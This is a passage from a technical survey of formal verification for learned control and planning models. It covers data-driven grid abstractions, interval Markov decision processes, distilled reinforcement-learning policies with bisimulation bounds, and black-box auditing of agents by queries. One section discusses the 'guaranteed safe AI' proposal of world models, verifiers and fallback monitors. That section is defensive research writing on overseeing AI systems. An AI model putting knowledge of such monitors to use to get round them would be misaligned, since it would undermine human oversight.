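The guarantee also gets weaker with every step. Their theorem guarantees that a run of m steps satisfies the task with probability at least (1 − μ)ᵐ. With μ = 0.1, that is only about 8% for a two-minute run, which has 24 steps of five seconds. The ship probably does far better, and both trajectories they show reach the dock. But raising the guarantee to 90% would require a μ of about 0.44%, and so about 540,000 runs per pair.

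In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) object that the guarantee for several steps doesn't follow at all. The samples in each cell are drawn from a chosen distribution, but the ship no longer follows that distribution after its first step. A controller might happen to always bring it into the 10% of the next cell where the list is wrong. The door robot had the same problem when a new route always left its gripper 4.5 cm from the handle.

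Coppola and colleagues therefore sample whole runs of a fixed length, with random starting states and random inputs. This gives a valid bound for the whole run, but only for randomly chosen inputs. To let a controller choose freely, they multiply the error by the number of possible input sequences. With two inputs and ten steps, that factor is 1,024. For the ship, with 64 inputs and 24 steps, it would be about 10⁴³, making the bound useless. To cover runs longer than the sampled ones, they need further assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the dynamics vary.

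### Limits on how fast the dynamics vary

A system has *Lipschitz constant* L if two runs that start a distance d apart and receive the same input always end at most L × d apart. For the cart, L is 1, because two carts that both drive 1.3 metres stay the same distance apart.

With this number, the engineer can use one run to bound where a cart ends from any point in a cell. A cart that starts in the middle of cell 3, at 3.5 metres, ends at 4.8 metres. Every other point in the cell is within half a metre of the middle, so a cart that starts at any of them ends between 4.3 and 5.3 metres. The list for cell 3 must therefore include the drop, although the recorded run stayed on the track.

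Now suppose the engineer believes that L is 0.3. The calculated range shrinks to 4.65–4.95 metres, and the list contains only cell 4. If the task is to reach cell 4, the program will drive the cart from cell 3, and any cart that starts beyond 3.7 metres will go over the edge. The proof is still correct for the model, but the model doesn't include the possibility of going over the edge.

Overestimating L is safe, but it can make the program rule out actions unnecessarily. With L set to 3, a run from the middle of cell 2 gives a range from 2.3 to 5.3 metres, so the program rules out driving from cell 2, even though doing so is always safe. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same effect in a learned model, where the Lipschitz bound can add transitions that do not appear in the data.

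Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, estimate a separate *growth bound* for each cell and input. This is a formula for how far a run can end from the undisturbed run that starts at the centre of the cell:

κ(r) = θ₁r + θ₂

Here r is the starting distance from the centre, θ₁ describes how the dynamics stretch that distance, and θ₂ allows for disturbances. (With several state variables, r and θ₂ are vectors and θ₁ is a matrix.) The optimisation problem is to find the smallest θ₁ and θ₂ that work for every starting point and disturbance, so it has infinitely many constraints, one for each possible run.

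*Scenario optimisation* keeps only the constraints from N randomly sampled runs and makes each of them stricter by a margin γ. If there are enough samples, every possible run is close to a sampled one, and the margin covers the difference. For a system with n state variables and no disturbance, the margin is

γ = 4L (ε η₁η₂⋯ηₙ)^(1/n)

where the ηs describe the size of a cell. Engineers choose ε, and a smaller value means a smaller margin but more runs. In one case study, a voltage converter with cells 0.005 units wide, the formula gives a margin of about 0.002.

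The resulting guarantee is stronger than that of Devonport and colleagues. With 99% confidence, the lists are right for every point in every cell, so the controller can run for any number of steps. If engineers repeated the procedure many times, about one model in a hundred could be wrong.

But the margin is proportional to L, which Kazemi and colleagues also have to estimate from data. Their program runs the system from many pairs of nearby starting points and records how much the distance between each pair grows. It takes the largest growth in each batch of pairs and fits a distribution to these maxima to estimate their upper limit. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate reaches the true value only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so a model built directly from it has no formal guarantee. Yet the margin depends on the same estimate, so the 99% guarantee holds only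 if the estimate of L isn't too low.

Suppose L is 1 almost everywhere but 5 in a small region that one sampled pair in a thousand hits. There is a 37% chance that a thousand pairs will all miss the region. If they do, the estimate will be close to 1, and the margin will be a fifth of what it should be. More recent methods haven't removed this difficulty. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates L with known rates of convergence, but these rates are also asymptotic.

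Some systems have no Lipschitz constant. In the door example, the door opens if the gripper starts 3.99 cm from the handle and stays shut if it starts 4.01 cm away. The results differ by the full swing of the door, however close the starting points are on either side of the cutoff. Gripping, pushing and bumping into things often produce such jumps, and most of the robot skills in the earlier cases depend on contact. The sampling method of Devonport and colleagues still works when there are jumps, because it doesn't require smoothness.

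For a few systems, the guarantee requires neither a constant nor a confidence level. In a *monotone* system, increasing any of the starting values never lowers any of the results, so runs from the lowest and highest corners of a cell bracket every run that starts in the cell. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* credits earlier researchers with a data-driven method that gives deterministic guarantees for such systems.

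### Comparisons on motors, engines and a power network

Kazemi and colleagues also controlled a simulated power network. When two of its three areas suddenly draw more power, a controller must adjust the load in the third to keep the frequency above 59.1 hertz. They compared the set of states from which each method's controller was predicted to succeed with a reference set computed from the true equations. Their own method found 91% of the reference states and no others. A method that used the estimated L directly found only 79%.

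A PAC method by Xue and colleagues found 97% of the reference states but also included 1,079 states that the reference controller didn't. Kazemi and colleagues checked one of these extra states and found a transition the PAC model had missed, in which a combination of disturbances takes the network out of the supposedly safe set.

The proof covers a version of the network with three state variables, reduced from a simulator with 30. The controller also kept the frequency above the limit when tested in the full simulator, but the proof does not cover that case.

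Lavaei and Frazzoli (2022), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Symbolic Abstractions with Guaranteed Confidence*, aim for a model that is complete as well as sound. They look for a function V that measures the gap between the real state x and the model's state x̂. For some σ > 0, some ρ ≥ 0 and some c between 0 and 1, V must satisfy

σ‖x − x̂‖² ≤ V(x, x̂)

V(x′, x̂′) ≤ max(c V(x, x̂), ρ)

where x′ and x̂′ are the next states under the same input. Once V is at most ρ, it stays there, so the two states never get further apart than √(ρ/σ). They use scenario optimisation to choose V, and they need a Lipschitz constant for the same reason as Kazemi and colleagues.

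The two case studies are a DC motor, with 156,052 sampled states, and a jet engine compressor, with 1,100,794. Both systems have two state variables, and both results have 99% confidence. The permitted gap is 0.37 for the motor and 0.35 for the compressor. These gaps are large when the task is to keep each variable between −0.5 and 0.5. To guarantee this for the real motor, the controller would have to keep each of the model's variables between −0.13 and 0.13.

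The printed formulas also contradict the result. For the motor, the paper gives

V = 0.2(x₁ − x̂₁)⁴ + 0.01(x₂ − x̂₂)⁴ + 0.2

with ρ = 0.021. This V is never below 0.2, so no pair of states satisfies V ≤ ρ, and the guarantee applies to nothing. The second condition fails too. When the two states coincide, V is 0.2, and with the stated c of 0.99 it would have to fall to 0.198 at the next step. The compressor's formula has the same constant term. These may be misprints, but nobody can confirm the 99% claim from the formulas as they stand.

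### Probabilities that are known only as ranges

All the guarantees so far assume either that there is no randomness or that it takes its worst value within fixed limits. When a car's wheels slip by a random amount, engineers usually want to know how likely the car is to reach its destination. A *Markov decision process* is a finite model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a given probability. An *interval* Markov decision process gives only a lower and an upper limit for each probability.

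Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn such intervals from records of a starting state, an input and the resulting state. Their method doesn't require the equations or the distribution of the noise, but it does require an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. The program draws a region around each recorded end state, large enough to contain the end states of all other starting points in the same cell under the same noise. For each possible next cell, the regions that lie entirely inside it count toward the lower limit of the interval, and all regions that touch it, including those inside, count toward the upper limit.

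For example, suppose that 60 of 100 regions lie inside the next cell and 80 touch it. A standard statistical formula then puts the probability of reaching that cell between about 50% and 87%, with 95% confidence. More data would bring the limits closer to 60% and 80%, but closing the remaining gap requires smaller cells.

The controller plans for the worst case, as if an opponent could pick any probabilities within the intervals at every step. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the real car's chance of success is at least the model's worst-case value. This holds for runs of any length.

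In the test, a simulated car had to park in a small maze without hitting anything. Its state was only its position, and the grid had 144 cells. The program needed 200 million samples and 72 minutes to build the model. The model checker then found the best controller in less than a second. At first the intervals were so wide that the model guaranteed nothing. Splitting each cell into nine parts, each with its own choice of input, produced a useful guarantee.

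Nazeri and colleagues calculate at least 95% confidence in the whole model by adding up the chance of error for every transition in the finished model. But the program also used the samples to pick the most promising of 121 inputs for each part of a cell, which favours inputs that happened to look good in the data. The published calculation doesn't correct for this. A full correction would widen the intervals by roughly a third.

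Few engineers have used these methods so far, partly for lack of software. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool for learning such models and computing controllers from them, and reports that no general-purpose tool existed before it.

### Eighteen data points instead of millions

Stronger assumptions can replace most of the data. *Abstraction-based Control of Unknown Continuous-Space Models with Just Two Trajectories* (Samari, Zaker and Lavaei, 2024) assumes that the next state is a polynomial of known maximum degree in the current state, plus a linear effect of the input. With two state variables and degree 2, the polynomial has only five possible terms: x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A handful of varied measurements is enough to determine how they combine.

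In the example, two recordings of nine steps each were enough for the program to compute a function like V and a rule for turning the model's inputs into real ones. The real state then stays within 0.183 of the model's state. This bound needs no confidence level because it is certain if the dynamics are polynomial and the measurements are exact. If the system also has dry friction or hits a wall, its dynamics are not polynomial and the guarantee no longer holds.

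Samari and colleagues use the two recordings only to prove that the model and the system stay close together. To fill in the model's table, they still have to start the system once from every cell with every input. At their resolution of 0.001, the square the state must stay in contains more than a million cells.

### What more dimensions cost

All of these case studies are simulations with two or three state variables.

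| System | Source | Variables | Cells | Samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Devonport and colleagues | 3 | 3,375 | 23,655 per cell and input | 99.9999%, with up to 10% error per step |
| Voltage converter | Kazemi and colleagues | 2 | 40,000 | 1,807 per cell and input, or 2,285 with disturbances | 99% |
| Vehicle among obstacles | Kazemi and colleagues | 3 | 88,500 | 3,127 per coarse cell and input, or 4,277 with disturbances | 99% |
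| Power network | Kazemi and colleagues | 3, reduced from 30 | 228,480 | 3,290 per cell and input | 99% |
| DC motor | Lavaei and Frazzoli | 2 | not stated | 156,052 starting states | 99% |
| Jet engine compressor | Lavaei and Frazzoli | 2 | not stated | 1,100,794 starting states | 99% |
| Car with random slip | Nazeri and colleagues | 2 | 144 | 200 million in all | 95% |
| Polynomial system | Samari and colleagues | 2 | over a million | 18, plus one run per cell and input | certain |

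No study in the table controls a robot arm because the grid would need too many cells. A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10⁴ cells in two dimensions. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have 100¹⁴ = 10²⁸ cells. A computer that processed a billion cells per second would need about 300 billion years to go through them. With the ship's 15 cells per axis, the arm would still need about 3 × 10¹⁶ cells, before adding dimensions for the positions of objects such as cups or doors.

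The data requirements grow similarly. In Lavaei and Frazzoli's formula, the number of samples is roughly proportional to (L/ε)ⁿ, where ε is now the error they allow in the optimisation. For the motor, L/ε is about 119. With the same settings, a problem in 14 dimensions would need about 10³⁰ samples.

Kazemi and colleagues start with coarse cells and halve them repeatedly, without re-estimating the growth bounds each time. For the power network, this cut the computing time from 88 hours to 50 minutes. Each grid takes less computation, but the number of fine cells still grows exponentially with the dimension.

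Engineers could also model each part of a system separately. Seven joints with two variables each would then need only 70,000 cells, or 10⁴ per joint. But swinging an arm's shoulder also pulls on its elbow, so the elbow's model has to treat the shoulder's motion as a disturbance. This makes the model's lists of possible next cells longer, perhaps until no controller works. Devonport and colleagues, and Lavaei and Frazzoli, leave such decomposition to future work.

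Learned predicates avoid this explosion by leaving out most of the state. In the Playroom, which has 33 state variables, 20 symbols were enough for planning. A grid has to divide every variable finely, even those irrelevant to the task.

### Proofs without names

A line in one of these controllers looks something like "in cell 1,842, apply input 17", and the ship's controller has up to 3,375 such lines. A reader could find a mistake in the two PDDL rules for opening a door within minutes, but nobody could find one that quickly in this controller. The grid spacing sets the boundaries between cells, so a cell doesn't correspond to anything a person would have a word for.

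Only the regions that engineers label in advance have a meaning. The parking task has two labels, "goal" and "unsafe". An auditor of the controller can read the definitions of these two regions, the task formula and the assumed Lipschitz constant, and leave the cells to the program. That is much less reading than the 345 rules of the Treasure Game. But the auditor won't learn from it why the car takes one route rather than another, and the proof doesn't cover hazards that nobody labelled as unsafe.

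A grid can also capture distinctions that a named symbol leaves out. AtHandle is true anywhere within 5 cm of the handle, but pulling opens the door only from within 4 cm. If AtHandle is treated as a single cell, the model must therefore list both an open door and a closed one as possible results of pulling. The handwritten rule listed only the open door, so it was not an over-approximation. If engineers divide the same 5 cm into rings 1 cm wide, pulling always works from the inner four and never from the outermost. A program could then look for a way to move the gripper inward before it pulls. The plan would be reliable, but it would refer to five numbered rings instead of AtHandle.

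## Checking a learned policy through a small discrete model

A neural network can learn which states to merge, so the resulting model can be much smaller than a grid. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use such a network to check a policy already trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is usually a large neural network, and nobody has written down the equations of its world, so a model checker can't analyse it directly. They therefore train a small finite model of the world, along with a simpler policy that imitates the original. A model checker can compute how likely the imitation is to reach a goal or run into a hazard, and a theorem limits how far the computed probability can be from the true one.

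### From four numbers to nine bits

In CartPole, a standard reinforcement learning task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed. An *encoder* network turns them into nine bits, so the model has 2⁹ = 512 abstract states, or codes. Three of the bits record facts that engineers define by hand: whether the cart's position is unsafe, whether the pole's angle is unsafe, and whether the attempt is over. The program sets these three directly from their definitions. The encoder learns the other six, which have no names.

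The original agent runs in a simulator, and the program uses recordings of its runs to train the encoder together with three other parts. A transition model gives the probability of each next code after each action. A decoder rebuilds the original input from a code, as in Latplan. The last part is a new policy that learns to copy the original agent, a process called *distillation*. The new policy receives only the code, so it treats all states with the same code alike.

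The 2021 system is a variational autoencoder, trained to make the recorded runs as probable as possible under the model. Without countermeasures, the encoder tended to give nearly every state the same code, which made the next code very easy to predict but the model useless. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by replaying rarely used codes more often and by rewarding an even spread of codes early in training.

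*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaced the earlier training objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability around. This avoided the collapse and made distillation up to ten times faster. The earlier model also predicted the bits independently, which, like multiplying symbol distributions, can give a high probability to combinations that never occur. The 2023 model predicts them one at a time, each based on the earlier bits.

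### What the model checker computes

Suppose in some code, the distilled policy's action leads back to the same code 99% of the time, ends the attempt safely 0.9% of the time, and leads to an unsafe state 0.1% of the time. If v is the probability of eventually failing from this code, then v = 0.001 + 0.99v, so v is 10%. The checker has one such equation for every code and solves them together by starting from a guess and updating it until the values converge.

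The published results use *discounted* probabilities, in which an event at step t is weighted by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the equation becomes v = 0.99(0.001 + 0.99v), and v is about 5%. A discounted failure value of 5% can therefore correspond to a 10% chance of failure, and the gap is larger when failures come later.

### How far the model can be from the world

Two states are *bisimilar* if they have the same labels and rewards, and if each action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to bisimilar states. An observer who saw only labels and rewards could not tell which of the two the agent had started from. Learned codes don't achieve exact bisimilarity, so Delgrange and colleagues use a bisimulation *distance*, which is zero for bisimilar states and grows as their behaviour diverges. Nobody can compute this distance directly in an unknown continuous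 world, but two single-step errors give an upper bound on it.

The *reward loss* is the average difference between the real reward and the model's reward. For the *transition loss*, take a real state s and an action a. Running the real system for one step and encoding the result gives one probability distribution over codes. Encoding s first and letting the model take the step gives another. The loss is the average distance between the two:

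L_R = E |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = E d(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

Here φ is the encoder, a bar marks the model's version of a quantity, and d is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of codes. Both averages are over the states and actions that occur in the long run when the *distilled* policy controls the real system.

Let V(s) be the discounted probability of reaching the goal (or the hazard) from s in the real system, and V̄(φ(s)) the model's figure. Then

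E |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ)

The fraction comes from adding up errors over time. At each step, the model's next code differs from the real system's with average probability at most L_P, and a difference at step t can change the discounted value by at most γᵗ. The sum L_P(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) equals γL_P / (1 − γ), the right-hand side. The matching bound for total reward is (L_R + γK L_P) / (1 − γ), where K limits the size of the model's values or how much they vary between codes.

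The theorem assumes that the agent keeps returning to the same set of states in the long run, which holds for any task that restarts after each attempt. Rewards must lie between −½ and ½ after rescaling. The encoder must also preserve the labels, which it does by copying their bits.

Suppose the transition loss is 0.01, so the model is wrong about one step in a hundred. The last column uses 0.131, the lowest loss in the 2023 experiments.

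| Discount factor γ | γ / (1 − γ) | Bound if L_P = 0.01 | Bound if L_P = 0.131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 13 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.99 | 131 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so any bound of 1 or more is uninformative. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an average difference of at most 0.05 would require a transition loss of about 0.0005, or one wrong step in 2,000. Engineers could choose a smaller γ to relax this requirement, but at γ = 0.5 an accident ten steps away counts less than a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

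The bound is also an average over all the states the agent visits, not just those where a run starts. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for the starting states alone, which replaces γL_P with L_P times the average length of an attempt. For attempts of 100 steps, with L_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound rises from 0.99 to 100.

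### Measuring the loss

To estimate the transition loss, the program runs the distilled policy in the real system. At each step it looks up the probability p that the model gave to the code that actually came next, and records 1 − p. The average of these numbers is the estimate. For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, the number of steps must be at least

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

Delgrange and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires 33,424 steps. That is far fewer than the 5.1 billion runs for the simulated ship, and it doesn't depend on the number of codes. But the bound multiplies the sampling error as well. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes 0.99 in the value, so even a perfect model would get a guarantee that rules out almost nothing. Reducing the 0.99 to 0.05 would take about 13 million steps. The formula for the number of steps also comes from an inequality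 that assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run depend on each other.

The estimate can be too high because it counts randomness as error. If the real system moves to one of two codes with equal probability and the model predicts those probabilities exactly, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues therefore expect the true loss to be lower than the estimate in many cases.

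This can't explain much of the loss in most of their test tasks. In the standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, the same action from the same state always has the same result, so apart from resets, the estimate equals the true loss, which comes from merging states. If a car takes five steps to cross the region that shares one code, the model can only give it a 20% chance of leaving at each step. That alone gives a loss of 0.32, even though the model's average crossing time is correct. Errors of this kind may largely cancel out over a run, but the bound counts each one as if it did the greatest possible harm.

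### Five practice tasks

The 2023 experiments covered CartPole and four similar tasks. The agent rocks a car back and forth to get it up a hill in MountainCar, swings a two-jointed arm up to a target height in Acrobot, balances a rod in Pendulum, and lands a small spacecraft in LunarLander. The table gives the losses that Delgrange and colleagues measured and the discounted failure value that their checker computed, with γ = 0.99. The bound column is 99 times the transition loss.

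| Task | Numbers in the state | Codes | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on the difference in value | Verified failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 53 | 0.035 |

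LunarLander has eight state variables, far more than the systems in the grid studies, and its model is still small enough to check. But every bound in the table is far above 1, so the theorem allows the true failure value to be anything from 0 to 1 in all five tasks.

Delgrange and colleagues got better evidence by running each distilled policy in the simulator and comparing its average discounted reward with the model's figure. The difference was 0.04 for LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other environments. If the rewards lie between −½ and ½, as the theory assumes, the discounted total can range from −50 to 50, so these differences are fairly small. However, the comparison covers only reward, not the probability of failure.

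The failure values are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so they can be much lower than the share of attempts that fail. In Acrobot, failure means that the attempt ends before the arm reaches its target, so it can only happen at the end. If failed attempts lasted 500 steps, each would count for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, and a verified value of 0.0022 would mean that one attempt in three fails. Readers also have to look up what "failure" means in each task. For LunarLander, the main text describes a check for an unsafe position or angle, but the formula in the appendix tests for a failure to land safely before the attempt ends.

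These guarantees apply only to the distilled policy, so an engineer who checks it and then installs the original network has none, even if the two score equally well. In these tasks, the distilled policies performed about as well as the originals on average over 30 attempts, so installing them instead would sacrifice little performance. Delgrange and colleagues found distillation laborious for policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots. The encoder must also run alongside the distilled policy, so the agent still depends on a neural network to convert its current state into a code.

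### Rooms on a known map

The discount factor causes the most trouble in long tasks. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues split such tasks into short ones, using a map that engineers supply. Their example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse full of forklifts and people. Engineers can easily draw a map of the rooms, but nobody can write equations for everything that moves inside them.

For each room and each exit, reinforcement learning trains a policy to leave by that exit without running into a hazard. The agent learns the codes and the policy at the same time, so there is no original network to distil. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes how the program updates the codes and the transition model after each action, and then the policy, which takes only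 codes as input.

A planner then chooses an exit each time the agent enters a room. It must track which door the agent came in by, because the path to an exit may be safe from one door but pass a hazard from another. The planner's model therefore has one state for each way of entering a room, however complicated the room is inside. The probability of getting from one room to the next is the discounted value of the policy for that exit, computed in the room's own model. Multiplying these values along a route gives the right total discount. For example, if the agent needs three steps in each of two rooms, the total discount is γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶.

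The loss measured when each room is trained separately may not apply to the combined controller, because the agent starts from random positions in training but only from doorways later. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the guarantees still hold if training covers every state that the combined controller can reach. The bound then includes an extra loss term for the model's errors in predicting where the agent enters each room. It also includes a constant K, but the theorem establishes only that K exists.

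The experiments tested the method in a grid world and in a map for the video game Doom, where the agent sees a frame of the game. In both, moving opponents attack the agent. Standard deep reinforcement learning struggled to learn the whole task in a nine-room grid world. The new method needed only four policies, one per direction, and reused them unchanged on larger maps and against more opponents.

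| Setting | Opponents | Attempts that reached the target | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
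| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The Doom predictions are close, even with more than twice the original number of opponents. The theory doesn't explain this, because with transition losses between 0.32 and 0.48 and γ = 0.99, the bound is again far above 1.

With three lives in nine rooms, the grid-world model predicts a discounted value 43 times the measured one. Delgrange and colleagues call the model's predictions consistent with the observations because each lies between the measured discounted value and the success rate, but the model is predicting the discounted value. A 70% success rate and the measured value of 0.010 correspond to successful attempts of roughly 420 steps, while the predicted value would correspond to about 50 steps at the same success rate. In the model, the agent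 apparently gets through the rooms much faster than it actually does, which matters if the warehouse robot has a deadline or runs on a battery.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar three-part approach for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the LunarLander experiment, the 16,384 codes and their transitions are the world model, the formula about landing safely is the specification, and the program that solves the equations is the verifier.

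The main objection is that a proof about a model applies to the world only to the extent that the model fits it. Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about physical things, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model in enough detail. The five practice tasks support his first point. Their verifier works, and the guarantee is empty only because the model's measured fit is too poor.

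Proponents accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but say the model needn't be exact. It can include every outcome that might happen, as the lists of possible next cells do in symbolic control. It can also include estimates of its own uncertainty, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system when observations contradict the model. They add that testing alone has a worse version of the same problem, since it covers only the situations somebody thought to try.

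The reply is convincing where engineers know the limits of what can happen, as they may for a motor or a power network. It is weaker for a model learned from data. In the dropped vial example, the model may not include the drop as a possible outcome, and a monitor would detect it too late.

Learning a suitable world model was still difficult in 2026, even for toy problems. In *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, a work-in-progress paper from May 2026, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues trained a model with 256 codes on pictures of handwritten digits, although ten codes would have been enough. When they turned every code back into a picture, only about ten were clear, and the rest ranged from blurry digits to mixtures of several. The model seldom reached the unclear codes in normal use, but a model checker takes all of them into account, and Hudák and colleagues warn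 that even a small probability of reaching one might be fatal for formal checking.

Hudák and colleagues also used the model checker Storm to find the policy itself, whereas Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez had checked a fixed one. In CartPole, Storm found policies that were competitive with those of a standard reinforcement learning method. But training was unstable, partly because the agent kept following Storm's policy and saw too little of the rest of the environment. Adding some random actions helped only somewhat, and the encoder often ended up using just a few codes. Hudák and colleagues want their learned models to come with PAC guarantees but have not yet achieved this.

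## Auditing a black-box agent by asking what its actions would do

In nearly every case so far, the people who built or trained the agent also produced its symbolic model. Someone who buys a household robot has to take such a model on trust, if there is one. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) shows how an outsider can build a model instead, by asking what would happen if the robot carried out various plans. The robot is a *black box*, meaning the outsider sees what it does but not how its software works.

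The assessor chooses the predicates and supplies a test for each one. The manufacturer needs to provide only a list of the robot's actions and a connection to a simulator. *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a doctoral dissertation on this approach, treats keeping these requirements small as essential, because manufacturers might otherwise refuse to support outside assessment.

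A query consists of a starting state and a plan. The robot carries out the plan in the simulator, and the response is the number of steps it completed and the state in which it stopped. The robot doesn't need to have a model of itself or know the assessor's predicates.

### Forty-nine models and three queries

An action's preconditions can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or place no condition on it. Its effects can make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of the nine combinations are redundant because the effect sets the predicate to the value the precondition already requires, which leaves seven.

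Suppose the assessor has two predicates, AtHandle and DoorClosed, and the robot has one action, open-door. There are then 7² = 49 possible models. In the correct model, open-door requires both predicates to be true and makes DoorClosed false.

| Starting state | Response to the plan "open-door" | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| AtHandle true, DoorClosed true | 1 step; AtHandle true, DoorClosed false | 6 |
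| AtHandle false, DoorClosed true | 0 steps | 2 |
| AtHandle true, DoorClosed false | 0 steps | 1 |

The first response rules out 43 models. The robot completed the step, so neither fact has to be false beforehand. The step also made DoorClosed false and left AtHandle true, so three possibilities remain for AtHandle and two for DoorClosed, or six models in all. The second query changes only AtHandle, and the robot fails, so the step must require AtHandle to be true. The third query settles DoorClosed in the same way.

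The program has to find such queries by itself. It fills in the model one *slot* at a time, where a slot is a predicate's place in the preconditions or effects of one action. It picks two of the three ways to fill the slot and looks for a plan for which the resulting models make different predictions. An ordinary planner can do this search by simulating two copies of the world in parallel, one under each candidate model, until the copies differ or one model allows an action that the other forbids. The robot then runs the plan, and the program discards any candidate whose prediction doesn't match the result.

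Verma and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that tries to load the same package into a truck twice. A candidate model in which a loaded package also stays at its old location predicts that both attempts will work. The robot can load it only once, so the program discards that model.

Each candidate leaves the remaining slots blank, so it represents every possible way of filling them. Rejecting a candidate removes three candidates with one more slot filled, nine with two more, and so on. Two actions and five facts give 7¹⁰ (about 280 million) models, and rejecting the first candidate for a precondition removes at least 80 million of them. The number of queries therefore grows roughly with the number of slots, which is far smaller than the number of models.

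Some queries do not distinguish between the candidates. If the door had been open in the second query, the robot would also have completed no steps, but either missing fact could have been the reason. In such cases, the program looks for a stored state in which the action works and changes its facts one at a time.

### How many queries it takes

Verma and colleagues tested the program on ten standard planning problems, whose rules they hid from it, and on two simulated games that showed each state only as a picture. For the games, they wrote a classifier for each predicate. The program found the correct model every time. The table shows some of the results, counting a predicate once for each way of filling it with an action's parameters.

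| Agent | Predicates | Actions | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (carrying balls) | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 535 |
| Sokoban, from pictures | 35 | 3 | 201 |
| Doors, from pictures | 10 | 2 | 252 |

Verma and colleagues don't explain why Doors, with only 40 slots, took 252 queries.

They prove that the program always finishes and returns only models that behave exactly like the agent. SkillWrapper's theorem, by comparison, allows an average error even after hundreds of episodes of practice. The stronger result is possible partly because the assessor can choose the starting states. It also assumes that rules written in the assessor's predicates can describe the agent exactly and that the tests for those predicates are always right.

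### A vocabulary that misses something

The first assumption fails for the door that opens only from within 4 cm. A query specifies that AtHandle is true, but the simulator has to put the gripper at a specific distance. If the simulator always places it 2 cm away, the door opens every time, and the audit returns a rule that fails at 4.5 cm. If the distance varies, the same query can get different responses, and no deterministic rule fits them all.

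The rules are also limited to an action's own parameters. Reaching door B takes the gripper away from door A, but reach-handle has only one parameter, the new door. So none of the program's candidate models can represent the robot leaving door A, which the handwritten rule also omits.

The second assumption fails if a classifier misreads a picture. The program never returns to a candidate it has discarded, so one misreading can leave a permanent error in the model. If the reading that decides each query had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the 201 queries for Sokoban would have an 87% chance of including at least one mistake. Verma and colleagues leave noisy readings to future work.

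Choosing the vocabulary doesn't protect the assessor from misleading names either. In one of the researchers' example definitions, on(a, b) is true when block a is directly in line with block b and higher up, so it is also true when a is two levels above b.

### From keystrokes to capabilities

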